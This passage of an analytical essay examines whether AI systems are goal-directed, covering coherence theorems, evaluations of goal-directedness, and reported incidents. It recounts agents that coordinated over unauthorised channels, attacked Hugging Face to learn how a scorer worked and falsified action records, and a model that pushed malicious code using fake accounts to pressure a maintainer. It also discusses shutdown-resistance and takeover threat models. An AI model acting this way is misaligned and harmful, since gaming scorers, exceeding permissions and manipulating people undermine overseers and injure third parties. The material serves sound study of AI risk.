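A utility function gives each outcome a score, and expected utility is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The argument usually appeals to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The theorem makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences:

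- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble with the same odds between Y and Z.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

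An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on. For example, suppose that someone would most like to visit Rome and least like to stay at home. We can set u(Rome) = 1 and u(home) = 0. If they are indifferent between a certain trip to Paris and a 70% chance of Rome with a 30% chance of staying at home, then u(Paris) = 0.7. An equal chance of Rome or Paris is worth 0.85 to them, so they should prefer it to an 80% chance of Rome and a 20% chance of staying at home, which is worth 0.8.

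Money pumps are a reason to accept the transitivity assumption, because they exploit agents with circular preferences, which violate it. The theorem itself shows how to describe an agent whose preferences already satisfy the four conditions, and does not involve traders or exploitation.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah attacked the last step of the argument by pointing out that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Suppose that a robot does nothing but twitch. Let h be a complete history of what the robot does and what happens around it, and define

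u(h) = 1 if h is exactly what happens, and 0 otherwise

The robot's twitching maximises this function, but nobody would call the robot goal-directed. The person with the mug could be defended as rational in the same way, because if the history they value most is the one in which they make all three swaps, they got exactly what they wanted for their $3.

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. The twitching robot's utility function just lists everything the robot does, so we can't write it down until we know how the robot behaves. But if we learn that a system maximises the number of paperclips, we can predict how it will act in thousands of new situations. A simple utility function like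 this seems to describe a goal.

We could also require utility to depend only on the state of the world, such as what a person owns and how much money they have. Then the three swaps are a mistake. But this requirement assumes that the agent cares about states of the world, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to prove. Shah agreed that the idea of maximising utility has some content if we specify what a system would do in every situation. But he still thought we couldn't conclude that AI is dangerous from its consistency without further assumptions about what it cares about.

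Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that an agent that already cares about outcomes has a reason to make its preferences consistent, because it loses something whenever they conflict. For example, an AI might spend money to speed up a delivery and then spend more to delay it. If it notices the waste and stops, it will become better at getting whatever it wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

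Grace's argument seems right for systems that already have conflicting goals, but it gives no reason for a system without goals to acquire them. For example, a protein-structure predictor doesn't waste anything by having no preferences about how biologists use its predictions.

### A Fabergé egg or a wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the first step. He argues that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. For example, some theorems about betting concern only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

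Completeness is the assumption he most doubts. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would tip the balance, just as it would between two identical piles of money. But they might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because we would need

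u(album) = u(egg) and u(album) = u(egg + $1)

although u(egg + $1) must be higher than u(egg).

A trader could try to exploit the gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album. They then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley points out that they don't have to make the second swap. They could adopt a policy of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. This policy never requires them to act against their preferences, provided that they know which offers are coming, think ahead, and have transitive strict preferences. They can't be exploited through the gap, even though they don't maximise expected utility.

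The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) had given a money pump for each of the four assumptions. Thornley's policy defeats the one for completeness, and the others assume that preferences are complete. One drawback of the policy is that the agent has to remember what it has turned down. Another is that the agent treats the album as better than the egg after the first swap, though it had no such preference before. An agent that made many choices might therefore come to act more as though its preferences were complete.

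Shah objected to Thornley's title by proving a small theorem. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to swap x for y, and suppose that no cycle of swaps makes it lose money overall. If A(mug, lamp) and A(lamp, clock) are both positive, then A(clock, mug) must be negative. Otherwise the three payments would add up to a positive total, and a trader could use the cycle as a money pump.

Thornley replied that this rules out circular preferences but not preferential gaps, and Shah had already noted that his theorem assumes completeness by giving every swap a price. In the end they agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Shah also said that a case for AI risk can't rest on such theorems alone and needs a separate reason to expect AI to be goal-directed. He thought there were plausible ones. *Let's look for coherence theorems* supports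 Thornley on the general point. It makes the claim that any agent does best by maximising expected utility more precise, and proves it false in general.

A preferential gap could also help make an AI accept being switched off. Thornley thinks that earlier attempts to design such an AI failed because they assumed complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences will often prefer either that people press the off switch or that they don't, which gives it a reason to interfere. If an agent had a preferential gap between the two, a small advantage to one outcome might not make it interfere.

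### Consistent preferences and obedience

Even an AI that perfectly maximised expected utility could get its goals from people. Suppose a manager tells an AI on Monday to move goods into a warehouse and on Tuesday to move them out again. The company pays twice and ends up where it started, like the owner of the mug. But if the AI's only preference is to carry out the latest instruction, its preferences have been consistent throughout, even though the manager changed their mind.

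Ngo thought that obedience was as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips. He thought that if developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of training data, it might become roughly as strong as the human survival instinct, which people sometimes override but usually follow. Yudkowsky instead compared obedience to a drive to maximise the number of one's descendants. Evolution selected for having descendants over an immense period, but people ended up wanting things that only tended to lead to descendants. He expected a desire for paperclips to be much easier to train than a desire to obey.

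Yudkowsky favoured goals over rules partly because the world is complicated. A rulebook that led to good results in every situation would be impossibly long, whereas a planner can start with a short description of the goal and work out the details. This is a good reason not to control a powerful AI with an enormous rulebook, but a weaker reason to doubt obedience, because an obedient AI could also receive a short description of a goal and plan in the same way. It is harder to ensure that training produces obedience rather than something that only looked like obedience during training, and we can't use the theory of rational choice to predict which we will get.

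## Do AI models pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable?

We can't work out from theory which goals training produces, so researchers have tried to measure how consistently models pursue the goals they are given. The main difficulty is that weak ability can look like a lack of goals. A beginner who loses every game of chess may be trying as hard as a grandmaster. When a model fails at a task, we can't tell from its score whether it lacked the ability or didn't use it.

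### Unable, or not trying?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities by first estimating what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

G = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result we would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance.

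In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically wrong by about 10%, so a careful builder would measure several times. Suppose that random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average. Model X measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of only 16 cm, so its goal-directedness score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Model Y measures so badly that it could reach only 15.5 cm, but it does reach that height, so its score is 1. Y is therefore more goal-directed than X, even though X builds taller towers.

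To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of a task separately. For example, they asked it to measure the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes a fifth of its actions went wrong at random while irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

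In the spring of 2025, "Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" measured how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities to pursue a given goal. Most fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The two newest models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came closest to using their abilities fully.

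This is weak evidence that newer models are more goal-directed, because the study left out models that reason at length before they answer. Those models kept making up the results of their own actions, which made them hard to test. A low score may also have a cause other than lack of effort. Keeping track of several subtasks may be an ability that tests of each subtask miss, just as someone who can drive and do mental arithmetic may do both badly at the same time.

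The measure also concerns only supplied goals. A perfectly obedient model that worked hard at whatever anyone asked would get the highest score.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activations as well as its behaviour. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a maze to a goal square, one step at a time. The researchers always showed it the whole maze, because even the best language models did badly when shown only part of one, and it would then have been hard to tell weak ability from weak pursuit of the goal.

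The model chose the best step less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, as we would expect if ability limited its performance. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

The model was less reliable when the maze contained something that looked like a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts,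 compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

Keys are usually worth collecting in games, so the model may have learned from its training text to collect them. If so, this is a mild case of something learned in training competing with a goal the model was given.

Probes recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's activations, along with the approximate positions of the model and the goal and plans for several steps ahead. The model's actions broadly agreed with this map, so some of its apparent wandering may have been sensible given the map's errors. We couldn't have discovered this from behaviour alone. However, the studies of rhyming showed that a probe can find information a model doesn't use, and these results come from only one fairly small model.

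### This piece of cheese, or any cheese?

Even perfect knowledge of a system's abilities may not reveal its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* considers a mouse that walks through a maze to some cheese. The mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. If there is no cheese in the maze, looking for it is indistinguishable from wandering. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. The paper accepts that Everitt and colleagues' method could deal with some cases in which an animal lacks the necessary ability, but concludes that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

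However, an experimenter can often tell apart goals that fit the same behaviour by changing the situation, as with the red and blue doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Here, the experimenter could replace the cheese with bread. With AI agents, we often need to distinguish the goal of completing a task from the goal of getting a passing score. An agent with either goal will usually behave the same way until it receives a task it can't complete.

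### Failing in the same way, or in a different way each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of successes. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way on every attempt. One that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in a different way each time. To tell these apart, they divide a model's error into two parts:

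error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 10² = 100, and all of it is bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an average squared error of 100. But its answers average 100, so it has no bias and all of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

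error-incoherence = variance / error

The first model's error-incoherence is 0% and the second's is 100%. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

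In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, though a long argument may make more answers seem plausible regardless of which model writes it.

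The researchers reduced the inconsistency by averaging several answers to the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the real world often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to suggest that models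 learn the right target before they learn to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers reward by mistake, since a model could learn to pursue those consistently.

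### How a better model can score as less coherent

Error-incoherence measures what a model's errors are made of, without regard to how large they are. Two invented models show why this matters:

| Model | Total error | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 90% |

B scores as less coherent, although its total error is a tenth of A's and its variance is less than an eighth of A's. B would still be the better choice for a long project that required a system to stay on target. So a system can become much more reliable at pursuing a goal even as its error-incoherence rises.

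The forum writer RobertM makes the same objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and adds that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments on model size found either no change or more consistent errors in larger models, so the abstract emphasises the exceptions. The small transformers in the experiment with the mathematical surface had a large bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence that they had a different goal.

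A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that varied behaviour can be the best strategy. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses unpredictably, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This would be a problem for anyone applying the measure to negotiation or games, but it doesn't affect questions with one right answer.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They argue that only a tiny share of the ways a complicated system could change over time would make it an optimiser, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM replies, with an argument taken from Claude Opus 4.5, that only a tiny share of systems produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably creates systems that do. This reply is convincing, and developers are making a considerable effort to train agents that keep working towards a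 goal through long tasks.

One of the paper's authors conceded in the discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The current version of the blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and presents the result about longer reasoning and action as the most robust.

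A defender of the paper argued that if training tended to produce brilliant planners with fixed wrong goals, their failures should be consistent, so varied failures are some evidence against that view. The evidence is weak, because a model with a goal of its own would have little reason to pursue it while answering a multiple-choice question about chemistry. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure bias only on tasks with a known target, which limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

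The author who replied to RobertM also mentioned that the study compared separate attempts at the same task, and didn't measure whether a model's errors were consistent within one attempt. An agent could pursue a different goal in each attempt and still pursue each one with great determination.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hundreds of AI agents showed great determination in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

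Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They worked out how to produce the required data without exploiting the flaw, in less than four hours according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the data. They spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the simple cheat would have been enough.

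The agents acted fairly coherently. They divided up the work, tried several approaches and kept going when one failed. Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. But some of their projects broke down in conflict, and METR found no sign that they had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period it studied.

The impossible tasks also help to identify the agents' goal. Many agents were confident that their task couldn't be done. If they had been trying only to do what the task asked, they could have reported this and stopped. Instead they looked for another way to get a passing score. Reinforcement learning rewards models for passing automatic tests, so it could well have given the agents the goal of getting a passing score.

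Another detail suggests that training influenced the agents' behaviour. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter the record of their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests that they may have learned to disregard this risk because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning. It also allows that they may have got the idea from the benchmark paper. OpenAI has separately said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but METR's investigation didn't cover that period or the origins of the behaviour.

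Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This may not mean that they cared about something other than their own scores, because their recruiters often chose agents with little of their budget left. In at least one case, a recruiter argued that an agent had nothing to lose because its record already contained data it shouldn't have seen. METR also noticed a general inclination to help "peers", which could be another tendency learned in training.

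The agents knew that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about one unusually persistent model, and weaker evidence about capable models in general.

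### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, with no known harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

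The conditions encouraged extreme measures. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the models ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake had left the tasks without an apparent solution, and that AISI hadn't realised it needed to tell the models not to manipulate people.

We can apply Hägele and colleagues' formula to the nine runs out of 43. Suppose we score a run as 1 if Mythos 5 took unauthorised action and 0 if it didn't, so that the intended result is always 0. The average squared error is 9/43, or about 0.209. The average result is also 0.209, so the part due to bias is 0.209² ≈ 0.044. The remaining 0.165 is variance, and error-incoherence is

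0.165 / 0.209 ≈ 79%

By this measure, the misconduct was mostly inconsistent, but in the worst run the model kept up a deliberate campaign against a real person. A model can therefore score high on error-incoherence and still pursue a goal persistently within a single run.

An innocent mistake about what was real can't fully explain Mythos 5's attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model thought everything was simulated, using simulated copies of the original challenge. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the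 problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic had already found a similar pattern in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic found that two problems recurred across the cases, "biased reasoning", in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, which the company describes as a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

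These problems are connected. If a model has been trained mainly to finish tasks, reasoning its way past an objection to continuing will help it finish. The model in the AISI case would then have taken the goal it was given too far, and the attack need not have served any other aim.

### Supplied, learned or persistent?

The possible explanations overlap, because training can also make a model pursue supplied goals too hard. But they lead to different predictions if we change the agent's situation:

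| Change | Supplied goal pursued too far | Goal of passing tests, learned in training | Persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task solvable | Misconduct mostly stops | The agent still cheats if cheating is easier | Misconduct continues where it serves the goal |
| Convince the agent that nobody will score the result | Little changes | Cheating becomes less common | Little changes |
| Cancel the task halfway through | The agent stops | The agent tries to pass whatever test comes next | The agent carries on, perhaps secretly |
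| Give it many unrelated tasks | Its misconduct has no common aim | It keeps trying to find out how the scoring works | It keeps working towards the same outcome |

On the current evidence, the Hugging Face break-in seems best explained by a learned goal of passing tests, and AISI's incident seems best explained by a supplied goal pursued too far. I don't see good evidence of a persistent goal in either case. The agents' efforts were closely related to the tasks they had received, which we would expect anyway if, as Soares argues, competence at long tasks implies wanting something.

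However, neither investigation included the most informative test, which would be to cancel the task during an attack and see whether the agent stopped. Activity on the message board fell sharply when many of the agents' runs ended, but that doesn't show whether the agents would have given up their goal if they had kept running. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and found none as serious as the four it already knew about. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but the search started by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed persistent goals that appeared in other ways.

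Researchers could test whether training produced a goal by training two versions of the same model, one with tests it can pass by cheating and one with tests it can't. If only the first version later attacked a scorer, the rewards for cheating would be the likely cause. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and working conditions produced them. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence for this, but it may not fully explain why the agent acted, given the invalid justifications in the AISI study.

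Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers tested them in the same kind of situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test. If it came from training, a model can become more capable while also becoming more willing to give up on a task it can't complete honestly. But if the newer models recognised the test, they might still behave like Mythos 5 when they don't suspect one.

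## Which dangers need a general or goal-directed AI?

The agents in the Hugging Face and AISI incidents were general models working hard towards a result. But an AI that is neither general nor goal-directed can still contribute to large-scale harm if something else supplies what it lacks. A person might use AI to hurt others, or automated systems might cause damage that nobody wanted. People might also gradually lose influence over their institutions, or an AI might take power from them.

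### Misuse: a person supplies the goal

A protein-design program takes a description of what a protein should do and returns some candidates. It is narrow and has no goal, and it works the same way for a drug company as for a poisoner. The poisoner decides what to ask for, judges the candidates, arranges the laboratory work and tries another approach when a step fails, so the poisoner and the program together are a general, goal-directed system.

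People used software to do physical damage long before modern AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The worm only followed instructions from its makers, who had chosen the target, studied the equipment and worked out how to reach it.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that was powerful only at biology. It predicts that the first large-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

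Specialised tools for biology are spreading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 23% of the best tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone could download and alter them. These percentages fit 13 of the 57 tools, with eight of the 13 fully open source. The rating took account of how accessible a tool was, so it isn't surprising that many of the worst-rated tools were open. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

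However, a design only becomes a weapon if someone makes it and it works outside a computer. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons as "limited and contested". It also noted that people were still essential to carrying out the work. The same design tools also have benefits. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) mentions that researchers have already used AI to design viruses that attack drug-resistant bacteria.

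### What a general model adds to misuse

A design tool mostly helps people who already know what to ask. A general language model can explain what to ask, interpret the answer and run the tool itself. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, therefore separates the concern that language models make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain from the concern that specialised models make new designs possible.

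This matters because few people have both the skill and the wish to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million would release a dangerous pathogen if they could, and that 30,000 people have the necessary skills. The expected number of people with both is

30,000 × 0.000001 = 0.03

If AI gave the same skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30. The calculation assumes that skill and malice are unrelated and that AI can replace practical skill as well as knowledge.

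The second assumption is more doubtful. *BioTIER* points to a gap between the knowledge models show on benchmarks and what people can achieve with them in a laboratory, though it says AI might provide some help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can help substantially more with developing weapons than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that an international group of experts warned in April 2026 that frontier AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

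Cyberattacks probably require broader abilities. Finding a flaw in one program can be a narrow task, since a computer can check whether an attack works. But an intruder in a company's network has to read unfamiliar code, guess how the staff set up their systems, and change plans when a password fails. Moonshot AI's experiment also suggests that much of this ability comes from general training in programming. A dangerous hacking system may therefore need to be good at programming in general, but it needn't be good at law or medicine.

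Goal-directedness also matters because a person's attention is limited. Someone who has to choose every step can direct only a few attacks at once, and a large team is more likely to include someone who makes a mistake or informs the police. An agent that can overcome obstacles by itself removes much of this limit. The attacker still supplies the agent's goal, and would find an obedient AI more useful than one with aims of its own.

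### Accident: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices fell sharply on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI models, so the crash is a good test of whether automated systems need intelligence to do serious damage together.

The official account is a joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the two American market regulators. It centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report in *The Flash Crash*, events unfolded as follows:

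1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts at first, as did other investors.
3. Some traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which carried the fall from the E-mini market into the stock market.
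4. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
5. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.
6. Many individual shares and funds kept falling because they had too few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
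7. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price, and most shares had recovered too.

The SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index fell 573 points in five minutes. At its lowest it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, which wasn't enough to trigger the existing market-wide trading halt. CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion.

The selling program followed a simple rule:

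contracts to sell each minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program sold without regard to price or time. Selling in proportion to trading volume makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But trading also becomes heavy when worried traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 for that reason, the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to own the contracts. In the 13 minutes before the pause, it sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

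The high-frequency traders didn't need to behave unusually for this to become a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings stayed the same as prices fell. Over the four days they studied, the traders who acted as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Researchers still disagree about how directly the selling program drove prices down. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex thought the program never placed orders for immediate sale, while another study found that half of its orders were for immediate sale.

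In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". The selling program had a target rate of sales, and other programs were presumably designed to make money on each trade. A falling market served none of these narrow goals, which people had supplied, and the damage came from how the programs interacted.

More general AI might prevent some such accidents, because it could recognise a sudden price of a penny for a large company's shares as an error. It could also make accidents larger. The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that similar AI agents can all make the same mistake when they meet an unusual case. If one model checks another's work and both have the same blind spot, their agreement will look like confirmation. Goal-directedness adds another danger, because a system that works round obstacles may also work round a safeguard,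 whereas the programs of 2010 did nothing to evade the five-second pause.

### Gradual loss: what people measure and what they want

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes one way people could also lose control without a crash or an attack. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. That method can't teach it to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. As AI improves, it will become much better at reaching easily measured goals, and people will increasingly rely on those measures as substitutes for what they really want.

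If a city judges its police by the number of reported crimes, a modestly capable system might help prevent burglaries, but a much more capable one might find it easier to discourage victims from reporting them. People could notice this and choose a better measure, and Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as the systems become too complicated to understand, people will need more AI to judge the fixes, and they will have to train that AI on something easy to measure too. Investors might then grow richer on paper while losing any real ability to influence the world with their money.

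None of the AI systems in this scenario needs a persistent goal, and each institution could use a separate specialist system. The systems do need to influence people well enough to exploit the difference between a measure and its purpose.

### Gradual loss: competition without a leader

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* focuses on the pressure on all systems rather than on what each one aims at. In its main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff better than people can. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They still sell people cheap goods, so governments struggle to show that they do any harm. Eventually they use up or destroy resources that humans need and machines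 don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others, so the group still gets there. In the production web, competition similarly pushes events toward the same outcome. Changing one company's aims may therefore achieve little, and Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems.

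If every company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to leave the farmland alone. In Critch's story, the companies' true objectives are hidden in networks that nobody understands. This partly answers the objection, but it brings back the possibility of AI systems with the wrong goals. Even without that assumption, competition could threaten the farmland, because an owner who protected it might lose business to one who didn't, and the owners might be unable to agree on a common rule.

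A simple calculation shows how strong such pressure could be. Suppose that companies run by AI begin with 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while companies run by people grow by 5%. After t years, the ratio of the first group's output to the second's is

(1 / 99) × (1.20 / 1.05)ᵗ

The two groups have equal shares of the economy after about 34 years, and after another 34 the AI-run companies have 99%. Nobody has to plan this, just as nobody planned for rattlesnakes to become louder. But the result depends entirely on the difference in growth, so a tax or regulation that removed that difference would leave the AI-run companies at 1%.

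### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of the argument. They make six main claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because the systems can't function without human work and thought.
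3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
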